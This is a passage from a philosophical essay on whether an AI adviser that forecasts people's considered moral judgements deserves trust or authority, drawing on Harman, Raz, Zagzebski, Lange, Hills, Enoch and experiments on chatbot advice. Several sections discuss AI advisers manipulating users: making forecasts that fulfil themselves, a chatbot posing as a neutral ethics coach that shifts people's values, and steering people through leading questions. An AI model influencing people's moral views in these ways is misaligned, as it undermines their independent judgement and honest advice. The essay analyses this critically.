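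In the other case, an agnostic is deciding whether to do a PhD at a university whose professors all think people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her believe in God. She should ignore this forecast if she thinks the place would ruin her standards of evidence, and follow it if she thinks it would make her notice a kind of evidence she has been missing. She might also think it would do some of each. Hannah could regard meeting the man who sold a kidney for his daughter's schooling in any of these ways, and the principle doesn't determine which is correct.

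It also fits new facts better than new arguments. The usual model assumes that a person has already worked out everything her beliefs imply, so only new evidence can change her mind. But Hannah may change hers because somebody points out a consequence of her existing beliefs. She could still have good reason to defer to a later self who has seen that consequence, though the proof that applies to the survey doesn't directly apply here.

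### How much reliability a forecast inherits

A forecast adds another source of error, because the adviser may be wrong about what people will think. Let *a* be the chance that its forecast of endorsement is accurate, and *r* the chance that the later judgement is correct. Suppose a listener starts at even odds on whether the adviser's twenty-first verdict is right. Suppose also that the later judges recognize right and wrong verdicts equally well, and that the adviser is no more likely to mispredict their judgement when that judgement is mistaken.

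The verdict can then be right in two ways. People may endorse it, as forecast, and be correct, which has probability ar. Or the forecast may fail and people may reject the verdict by mistake, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − r). So:

Pr(the verdict is right) = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

For an adviser whose forecasts are 95 percent accurate, this gives:

| Chance that the later judgement is correct (r) | Calculation | Chance that the forecast verdict is right |
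|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 | 0.32 |

The same excellent forecaster is therefore a good, useless or harmful guide, depending on whose judgement it forecasts. In the last row, a listener who knew that r was 0.3 should believe the opposite of what the forecaster expects people to endorse, and she would be right 68 percent of the time.

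Subtracting the result from r shows how much the listener loses by relying on a forecast instead of waiting for the judgement itself:

r − [ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)] = (1 − a)(2r − 1)

When r is above one half, this is never negative, so the forecast is never a better guide than the judgement, and it is equally good only if a is 1. Improving the forecaster helps less than improving the judges. With r at 0.8 and a at 0.95, the result is 0.77. Raising a to 1 lifts it to 0.80, while raising r to 0.9 instead lifts it to 0.86. Someone funding this adviser would usually do better to pay for the panel's reading and discussion than for more accurate forecasts.

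Suppose Hannah starts by giving the verdict that payments are permissible only a 5 percent chance. If she treated the forecast as the word of an independent witness, she would multiply her odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and end up at about 15 percent. But her later self won't be independent, because she will still have Hannah's present reasons, unless she forgets them, and will have decided that they aren't good enough. If Hannah weighs those reasons against the forecast, she may be counting them twice. She needs to know how often people are right when reflection overturns a firm conviction, and she can't get that from an overall accuracy of 80 percent for their considered judgements.

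An overall figure can mislead the other listener too. Suppose panels are right about 95 percent of questions on honesty and 65 percent of questions on punishment, with equal numbers of each. Their average is 80 percent, but if the twenty-first verdict concerns punishment, its chance of being right is about 64 percent. The adviser could predict the panels equally well on both subjects, so its score would not reveal this difference.

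The result also depends on how often the adviser mispredicts people in the cases where they are morally wrong. Let c be the share of all cases in which both mistakes occur. With a at 0.95 and r at 0.8, the adviser's verdict is right in a share 0.75 + 2c of cases. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, c is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which gives 0.77 again. If the adviser mispredicts people only where they are morally right, c is 0 and the result falls to 0.75. If it mispredicts them only where they are morally wrong, c is 0.05 and the result rises to 0.85, above the panel's own 0.80.

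An adviser of this last kind would foresee most of the panel's moral mistakes, but every vote it failed to foresee would be a moral mistake by the panel. Someone might have this record if they sometimes followed the moral truth and expected others to do the same. The forecast verdicts can be right more often than the panel only if more than half of the adviser's misses fall on the panel's moral mistakes. But a score of nineteen doesn't show what this share, c, is, for the same reason that it doesn't show whether the adviser was modelling the panel or using moral knowledge. Somebody would have to judge the verdict itself to find out whether the one missed vote was a moral mistake.

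### Being glad later

Hannah might also ask how she would feel after a change of policy. Many people make difficult decisions by imagining which choice they would later be glad they made. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realized she would be glad the next day if she had worked and concluded that she should, which seems like excellent reasoning.

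Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that if she has one, she will love the child and be glad it exists. She would be wrong to infer that she should have a baby now, because waiting would make her life much easier and make her a better parent. Yet this inference has the same form as Harman's about the paper.

Harman rejects the explanation that love would distort the girl's later judgement. Once grown, the girl might fully understand that waiting would have been better for her education and for her as a parent, and still prefer that this child exists. That preference would be reasonable because she would love this particular person. But at fourteen she doesn't yet have a child to love, so she doesn't have that reason when she chooses.

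Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. They may come to love the adult he becomes, whose deafness has shaped much of his character and friendships, and be glad they left him as he was. Harman thinks they should still have chosen the implant, but admits that this is controversial. Someone who disagrees can still accept that the parents' expected gladness is not a good reason to refuse the implant, since it would be just as predictable whether or not the implant would have been better for their son.

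In these cases people will be glad whichever way they choose. If the girl waits, she may have a different child in her twenties, love him, and be glad that she waited. Comparing how glad she would be doesn't help either, because the worse choice can produce the stronger gladness. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary doesn't have one, she'll be mildly glad that she was sensible, but if she does, she'll find it unbearable to think of that child never having existed.

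Harman doesn't think these cases refute Reflection as a principle about belief. Whenever we believe something, we aim at the truth, and what is true doesn't depend on whom we love. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change with our attachments. Endorsing a verdict is more like believing something than like preferring it. So the prediction "You'll be glad you did it" is weaker evidence than "You'll judge that it was right", even when both are certain to come true.

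People may confuse being glad about a decision with judging it right. A mother who is glad she had a child at fourteen could easily say that it was the right decision. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman discusses the objection that parents' testimony about parenthood is unreliable because they reflect on how glad they are that their children exist. An adviser that correctly forecast such testimony would reproduce this fault.

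Later gladness about a choice is still often good evidence that the choice was right. Harman would be glad to have worked on the paper because working was the better choice, which is also why she should have worked. She counts such gladness as a reason to think a choice right unless something defeats it. It could be defeated, for example, if the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, or would come from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. So Hannah should ask what would explain her later approval.

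The panel in the original example only read and argued about its verdicts, so its members had less chance to grow attached to the results. A city that asked its residents about a car ban ten years after introducing it would have this problem. Some would have moved house or opened cafés in the new squares, and wouldn't want to give them up. An adviser could help by making two forecasts, one of what residents would endorse after ten years with the ban and the other after ten years without it. If each group would endorse whatever it had, neither forecast would say much about the ban. If both would endorse the ban, attachment to the existing arrangement would be a less likely explanation. Harman considers a similar rule, that a person should do something if she would reasonably prefer to have done it whether or not she does it. None of her cases contradicts the rule, but she leaves open whether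 there could be reasonable aversions that would, in the way that reasonable attachments defeat the simpler argument. (Whether the prospect of later thanks could justify forcing a choice on somebody is a different matter.)

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A weather forecast has no effect on the rain, but an endorsement forecast can affect the endorsement. Suppose that 40 percent of a large panel would endorse a verdict if left alone, and that one member in five, whatever their own view would have been, adopts the outcome the adviser announces. If it announces that most members will endorse the verdict, the share who do is:

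0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%

If the adviser announces that most will reject the verdict, only 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent will endorse it. Either forecast would come true, but only one would have been accurate if the adviser had kept quiet. An adviser with this much influence could have a perfect record on closely divided questions without knowing anything about what the panel thought.

People can be more suggestible than that, at least when they answer straight away. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an online experiment from May 2023. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers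 presented the advice with or without an argument and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", which made eight groups. The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who afterwards correctly identified both the adviser and the advice.

| Source given for the advice | Argument included | Judged pushing right after advice in favour | Judged pushing right after advice against |
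|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | no | 78% | 19% |

Between 70 and 77 percent of the participants accepted ChatGPT's recommended verdict, whichever one it was. If ChatGPT had predicted that most people would agree with its recommendation, it would have been correct either way. Neither including an argument nor naming ChatGPT as the source made a statistically significant difference.

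Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma and justify their answer to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice when it came with an argument, those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated its author's moral authority lower than those who thought a moral adviser had (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they found the identical advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). These ratings fit the explanation but don't establish it.

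The experiment is a limited guide to considered judgement. It used a single dilemma, which the researchers chose because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it in an earlier study. Every group received advice, so the experiment measured the difference between the effects of the two recommendations, but not how far either moved people from the answers they would have given without advice. Since then, ChatGPT has also stopped recommending a side when users ask about this dilemma. Finally, participants did not have a year to think, whereas a panel member who followed bad advice in the first week might abandon it by the twelfth month, after hearing the objections.

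Unlike a recommendation, an announced endorsement forecast tells people what others will think and leaves them to draw their own conclusion. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested the effect of very similar information. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster hadn't told their partner about being a millionaire. Forum users had given 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas.

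The researchers showed 2,159 participants two dilemmas each and recorded their verdicts and how confident they were. One group then saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how many users on each side had sounded certain, and a third saw both figures. A control group instead did a topic-selection task for each dilemma. Nobody saw the forum users' arguments. Everyone then gave their verdicts and confidence ratings again.

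Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3 percent of judgements in the control group, 15.9 percent among people who saw how opinion was divided, 10.6 percent among those who saw only how certain each side was, and 12.1 percent among those who saw both. Seeing how opinion was divided also made some people more confident. Among judgements that weren't already at the top of the confidence scale, confidence rose for 25.9 percent in that group, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

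These effects are much smaller than the gap in the trolley experiment, and many of the participants whose judgements weakened lost confidence without changing their verdict. Even so, effects of this size could decide a close vote. Participants who found themselves in the minority were also less likely to waver if their own side had sounded at least as certain as the majority. An adviser could therefore protect an unpopular verdict by announcing that its supporters would be very confident, or undermine it by announcing that they would have doubts.

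It can be rational to change one's mind on learning what other people think. If thousands of sensible users disagree with you about the millionaire, you may have missed something. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they have been following one another, and announcing a forecast could start them doing so before anyone has formed an independent view.

Influence through argument isn't always a defect either. If the adviser wins people over by pointing out a real consequence of the car ban that they had overlooked, their endorsement may be more likely to be correct. The influence is a defect when the adviser could have won them over just as easily to the opposite verdict, because their endorsement is then no more likely when the verdict is right than when it's wrong. For a listener who starts at even odds, that makes r 0.5. The inheritance formula then gives 0.5 for every value of a, so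 even a perfect record of forecasts is no evidence about whether the verdict is right.

### What hiding the forecasts leaves open

The sealed envelope prevents the panel from learning what the adviser expects, so its members can't conform to the forecast. But the adviser might still affect the vote. If it helped to compile the reading list, it could have chosen persuasive articles on one side and dull ones on the other. An organizer who knew the forecast might also let a discussion continue when it was moving toward the predicted verdict. So the organizers shouldn't know the forecasts either, and people with no connection to the adviser should choose the reading.

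Influence from before the year began is harder to deal with. The adviser in the example never met the panel, but a popular chatbot might have talked to half its members for years about their marriages and their parents' care. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which a chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach, suggests that even short conversations could matter. The popular chatbot wouldn't need to identify the panel members in advance. If it had encouraged millions of users to put personal choice before family loyalty, it could register a verdict that favours personal choice and expect a randomly chosen panel to endorse it. Members who had never used the chatbot might have picked up the same view from friends who had.

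Organizers could test for some of this by randomly giving some panels an assistant that leans towards a verdict, others an assistant that leans against it, and others no assistant. All panels would get the same facts and time. If every panel ended up endorsing the verdict, the assistants probably didn't cause the endorsement. If each panel came to agree with its own assistant, a forecaster who knew each panel's assistant could predict every vote, but those votes would be very poor evidence of what is right.

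Such a test can detect only what an assistant does during the experiment. To measure the effect of years of earlier conversations, the organizers would need people who had never used the assistant or spent much time with anyone who had, but who were otherwise like everybody else. If the assistant has hundreds of millions of users, the organizers may be unable to find enough such people to fill a panel.

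## From reliable forecasts to authority over belief and decision

Suppose the organizers do find enough people whom the adviser has never influenced, and a panel of them is right about 80 percent of moral questions after a year of reflection. If the adviser predicts the panel's verdicts with 95 percent accuracy, its answer to a new question has about a 77 percent chance of being right. A listener with no view of her own has a good reason to believe it. But most listeners do have views, and they need to know whether to revise them when the adviser disagrees. Somebody else may also want to act on the adviser's word against a listener's will.

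### When an adviser's word replaces one's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer starts from the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, a mountain guide normally has authority over a hiker if following the guide's instructions, rather than choosing the path herself, will help her act better on the reasons she already has, such as wanting to get down alive. Raz adds that the guide's instruction pre-empts the hiker's own reasoning about the path, meaning that it replaces her reasons instead of being added to them. *The Service Conception* notes Raz's clarification that the hiker may still act on any reasons of her own that favour the path the guide chose.

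Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends this account to belief. If someone is an epistemic authority for me, her believing something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons. Raz supports this replacement, called pre-emption, with an argument about buying and selling shares that also works for moral questions. Suppose a listener answers 65 percent of yes/no moral questions correctly on her own, an adviser answers 77 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions in a hundred, and the adviser will be right about 27 of those. The listener will be right 77 times in a hundred if she always follows the adviser, but only 71 times if she sides with herself in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements.

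Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption, objects to this defence of it in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014). An investor must either sell or keep her shares, but a believer can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and the listener should then do the same. That reply is fair when a doctor says a scan is inconclusive. But the adviser with the sealed list only forecast endorsement or rejection, so its record doesn't show whether it can tell when to suspend judgement.

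Zagzebski offers two ways to justify taking someone as an authority. I may conscientiously judge that I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working things out myself. Or I may judge that a belief I take from the authority is more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection than one I work out myself. Zagzebski includes the second because we can't check our faculties without using them. In her view, our only test of whether a belief is true is whether it keeps surviving reflection as our experience grows.

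An adviser that predicts what people will endorse on reflection fits this second standard extremely well. It wouldn't need moral insight, or even beliefs, since Zagzebski allows that a thermometer or a GPS system can be an authority. So the adviser could be an epistemic authority for someone even if the sceptic is right that it only models people.

But the standard concerns the listener's own reflection, while the record is of forecasts about panels. If a panel endorses a verdict by seven votes to five, there is only a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen member endorsed it. The listener would need a record of forecasts about herself, or about people who reflect much as she does.

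The adviser could build such a record with the Klansman too, and would then be an authority for him and confirm his racism. Zagzebski answers a related worry from the philosopher John Cottingham, who thinks historical accident shapes the moral views of authorities as much as our own. She concedes this is a serious danger, but says we can still recognize the wisdom of people like Socrates and the Buddha. If so, the listener picks her authorities by recognizing wisdom, which a forecasting score doesn't measure.

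Anne Baril raises a different doubt in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Perhaps some people will be best able to endorse their lives on reflection if they work out their moral beliefs for themselves, because understanding such important matters is part of living well. Such a person might regret having copied her moral beliefs from an adviser, even if she still agreed with all of them.

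### The adviser's word as one reason among others

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers whether we should treat a reliable AI system as Zagzebski treats a human authority. He thinks some systems may qualify as authorities, but that pre-emption, where an authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons, is even riskier with them than with people. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. A system can also shape what its users read, which makes its errors harder to notice. And if it gives no reasons, users who set aside their own have none they understand.

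Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her own. To see how this could help, suppose, in addition to the earlier figures, that in a fifth of their disagreements the listener knows something important that the adviser hasn't considered, such as what the patient said to her last night, and that she is right in 80 percent of those cases. If she trusts herself there and follows the adviser everywhere else, she'll be right about 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for always following it. But she gains only if she can distinguish those cases from ones where she is merely being stubborn and wrongly thinks she knows something the adviser doesn't.

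Lange turns this view into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, if the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise she should defer. This rule is fairly close to Zagzebski's view, since Zagzebski also allows exceptions, accepting that a Catholic may conscientiously reject a particular teaching of the Church while still trusting it in general. Lange and Zagzebski disagree mainly about what happens to the listener's own reasons in the ordinary case.

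Lange's rule gives little authority to an adviser whose only credential is its forecasts. The notary's count validated the adviser only as a predictor of votes, so strictly speaking, every moral verdict falls outside its validated domain, including the nineteen that the panel endorsed. The listener can bring moral verdicts back into that domain by arguing that panels are good judges, but only on subjects where she has some reason to think so.

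The count is an imprecise measure even of how well the adviser predicts votes. An adviser whose true accuracy was 75 percent would still get at least nineteen of twenty right about once in 41 attempts. If the first twenty verdicts were about hospitals and city streets, and the twenty-first is that we ought to rescue wild animals from starvation, the adviser may be worse at predicting the vote on this less familiar question, and the panel may be worse at answering it. If the adviser's accuracy falls to 70 percent and the panel's to 60, the forecast verdict has only a 54 percent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4).

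If forecasting accuracy made someone an authority on the verdicts, the dissenter would also be an authority, comparably reliable but in disagreement with the adviser, and under Lange's rule the listener should defer to neither. The natural reply is that the listener is deferring to the panel and using the adviser only to find out what the panel would say. That is sensible, but it treats the adviser as a good opinion pollster rather than an authority on the verdicts.

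Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his requirements. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do a narrow task, have gone through rigorous clinical validation, and give doctors a way to question odd results. Doctors can usually find out later whether the patient had cancer.

### Believing a verdict without knowing why it is right

In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath describes a man who can see nothing wrong with eating meat. His wife, who knows no more about farming than he does, tells him it's immoral. He becomes a vegetarian, and when people ask why, he says that his wife told him eating meat is wrong. Nobody would find it odd if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction. McGrath thinks he could still gain moral knowledge from his wife, as he could gain knowledge from a physicist, if she really is the better judge,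 but something seems to be missing.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks it is understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong and explain it in her own words. She can also work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and give the right reasons if she knows only that it is wrong. She can do these last two things for similar cases too. People gain these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so one person cannot simply give them to another.

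Accepting on the adviser's word that a doctor may not hide a diagnosis gives a listener none of these abilities. Suppose the next patient says, before any tests, that she never wants to hear bad news. Someone who understands that hiding a diagnosis takes a decision away from the patient will see that this patient has already decided, and that respecting her decision may mean saying nothing. A listener who knows only the verdict can't tell whether it still applies, and would have to ask the adviser again every time the facts changed.

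Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of what people do. She starts from Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. She adds a third who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, and that moral advice can supply good reasons in the same way. Hills replies that we would credit the doctor, not the patient, with medical expertise, and should similarly credit the moral adviser rather than the person who obeys. Her reply is weaker when the adviser only models people, because such an adviser has no understanding to credit.

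*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. A nurse who has sat with dying patients may see at once that a silence is cruel without being able to say why. If this is right, a person can understand more than she can explain. But this doesn't give moral understanding to someone who receives only a forecast, because she has neither the explanation nor the experience.

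Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognizing it unless it's blatant. When the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. An adviser that accurately predicted what these women would say about a remark would be very useful to Peter when none of them was in the room. He'd still be relying on the women, with good reason, because they notice things that he misses.

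### Deferring to avoid wronging someone

David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a moral duty to minimize our risk of doing wrong. So if somebody is more reliable than I am about a moral question, deferring to her may be admirable and even obligatory.

Suppose a dying patient asks a nurse whether his treatment is working, and his family has begged the staff not to tell him that it isn't. The nurse has a 35 percent chance of acting wrongly if she relies on her own judgement and a 23 percent chance if she follows the adviser. It would be rather self-indulgent to accept the greater risk of wronging the patient for the sake of her own moral understanding. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts much of this despite his doubts about deference. If a person can learn a moral fact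 only by deferring, or if learning it any other way would be very burdensome, she should perhaps almost always defer, though it would still have been better to learn it another way.

Enoch's argument doesn't require the adviser to give reasons. It doesn't obviously require the adviser to be a moral expert either, since anything that lowers the risk of wrongdoing would serve the same purpose. An accurate forecast without reasons therefore fails Hills's standard but can meet Enoch's, though only if the people whose judgement it predicts are better judges than the listener.

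The words "other things being equal" also matter, because the nurse's 23 percent measures how often mistakes occur, not how serious they are. If panels tend to go wrong about people they don't sympathize with, the adviser will reproduce those mistakes, which may be among the worst. Educated readers in 1920 might have given sound advice on a hundred questions about promises and debts but approved the forced sterilization of people in institutions. Someone who followed a forecast of their views on everything could have done far more harm than her neighbours while doing wrong less often.

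Enoch also tries to explain why deference seems fishy even when it's justified. We want people to respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong. We'd like the nurse to be moved by the patient's fear, and not just by the thought of doing whatever is right. He thinks our unease about moral deference is part of a wider unease about relying on opaque evidence in moral matters. A forecast of a vote is extremely opaque in this sense, because the nurse learns from it only that a dozen people would end up on one side, and nothing about the patient.

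### Advisers that prompt reflection

If the problem is that verdicts come without understanding, designers could build advisers that don't issue verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish authority machines, which tell users what is right, from inspiration machines, which help users see it for themselves. An inspiration machine might prompt a user to consider why someone would choose the vegan pizza over the steak, or explain some relevant moral theory and leave the user to judge whether it applies.

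Landes and colleagues worry mainly that authority machines would cause deskilling. Drivers who always follow a navigation app get worse at finding their way, and people who always follow a moral adviser might get worse at moral judgement. If the machine then broke down, they would be no better than before, and perhaps worse. Landes and colleagues think losing moral skill matters more than losing one's sense of direction, because moral skill is valuable in itself. They also report Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their communities to use their own moral judgement, and that those who always defer free-ride on everybody else's.

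Free-riding would eventually undermine the adviser's forecasts too, because whatever moral value they have comes from people who think for themselves. If most people took their moral verdicts from the adviser, the next panel would consist mostly of people repeating those verdicts.

Another advantage of an inspiration machine is that people can learn from it even when it is unreliable. Landes and colleagues imagine Sonja, a biologist, whose colleague Rahij always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. She doesn't have to trust Rahij, because she can check her own figures. But she normally ignores his jokes, whereas she has good reason to check when Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks whether she ran the right tests.

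This suggests a modest use for the adviser's record. Hannah could respond to the forecast that she'll change her mind about paying kidney donors as she would to a question from Billy, by spending an evening on the best arguments for payment.

This approach has limits. The nurse on the night shift doesn't have an evening to spend on it, and questions can steer people just as statements can. Landes and colleagues admit that "are you sure you want to order steak?" may be a disguised assertion. Like the supposedly neutral ethics coach, a machine that asks questions may push its users in a direction it never states.

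### Predicted thanks as a licence to coerce

So far the listener has been free to ignore the adviser, but practical authority would take that freedom away. Raz's normal justification thesis requires the adviser's guidance to be better than the listener's own judgement, and Raz adds the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A hiker's decisions in a storm meet this second condition, but the choice of a husband probably doesn't, even if a computer could choose better. An instruction from a legitimate authority also creates a duty, whereas a driver who ignores her GPS hasn't disobeyed it.

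In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone offered predicted approval as a reason for overriding a patient's refusal. Under his "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment, the state may put someone in a psychiatric hospital against her will if she is likely to be grateful once treatment has restored her judgement. Stone also required a reliable diagnosis of severe illness, the prospect of major distress without treatment, and an available treatment that a reasonable person would accept. The illness itself also had to have impaired the patient's ability to decide. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), the philosopher Rosemary Carter argued more generally that a person's later consent can justify earlier interference for her own good.

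In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999) tested whether psychiatric patients later agree that they needed to be in hospital. They interviewed patients soon after admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52 percent later said they had needed it. Only 5 percent of the others changed their minds in the opposite direction. But patients' views of how much coercion they had faced stayed much the same, and they didn't feel any better about having been there. Those who had felt coerced generally weren't grateful, even if they now agreed they had needed to be in hospital.

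So a doctor who predicted that every unwilling patient would later agree that they had needed to be in hospital would have been right about half the time. She would have been right much less often if she had predicted that they would thank her. A patient can believe that she needed to be in hospital without believing that the doctor was right to force her. She might think that an unhurried conversation or the offer of a bed on a quieter ward would have persuaded her to go in willingly.

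The study can't show what these patients would have thought if the hospital had sent them home. Some might have recovered and been glad they stayed out, so the patients' gladness may be a product of the outcome itself. Not all of them were legally committed, since people who enter hospital voluntarily can also doubt that they need to be there.

Better forecasts would reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose an adviser could predict with 90 percent accuracy whether each unwilling patient would later agree that they had needed to be detained. Among 100 such patients, of whom 52 would later agree, it would correctly identify about 47 and wrongly include about five of the other 48. If a hospital detained only the patients the adviser picked, about one in eleven of those detained would never accept that they had needed it.

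Even a perfect forecast of consent isn't consent. If I'm certain that my neighbour would lend me her bicycle, I still have to ask, and if she says no, I can't take it on the grounds that she was very likely to say yes. Her consent would give me permission, while a prediction only gives me information about what she would do. If I rely on the forecast instead of asking, she also has no chance to refuse, set conditions or change her mind.

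Later approval cannot supply the consent that was missing at the time. A patient who has recovered can forgive her doctors or decide that she has no complaint, but while she was in hospital she was saying no, and they had only their expectation that she would change her mind. They also had a good deal of control over whether she would, because a patient who learns that staff regard agreement as a sign of recovery has a strong incentive to agree.

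Defenders of this kind of paternalism can reply that the comparison with the bicycle assumes a competent neighbour. Surgeons operate on an unconscious stranger without asking because she can't answer and would almost certainly want the operation. A man who refuses food because he believes his family is poisoning him can speak, but his refusal comes from a delusion. If he would thank the doctors once it lifted, treating him may respect his values better than letting him starve. Stone would add that this is why he required impaired judgement and effective treatment, and didn't let doctors detain anyone whose gratitude they could predict.

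This is a strong reply in such cases, but the doctors are entitled to override the man because he lacks capacity. The forecast helps them work out what he would want. If he were thinking clearly and refused treatment for his own reasons, an equally good forecast that he would later thank them wouldn't entitle them to detain him. Suppose Hannah, who is also thinking clearly, runs a transplant charity and refuses to spend its money on paying donors. The adviser's forecast that she will come to approve of such payments doesn't entitle anyone to make them with the charity's money.

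Some patients who have been ill before can avoid relying on predictions by writing down, while they are well, what they want doctors to do if the illness returns, including whether to admit them over their protests. If a patient does protest, people disagree about whether her earlier or later wishes should prevail. But she has at least had a say, and she could have revoked the document at any time while she was well.
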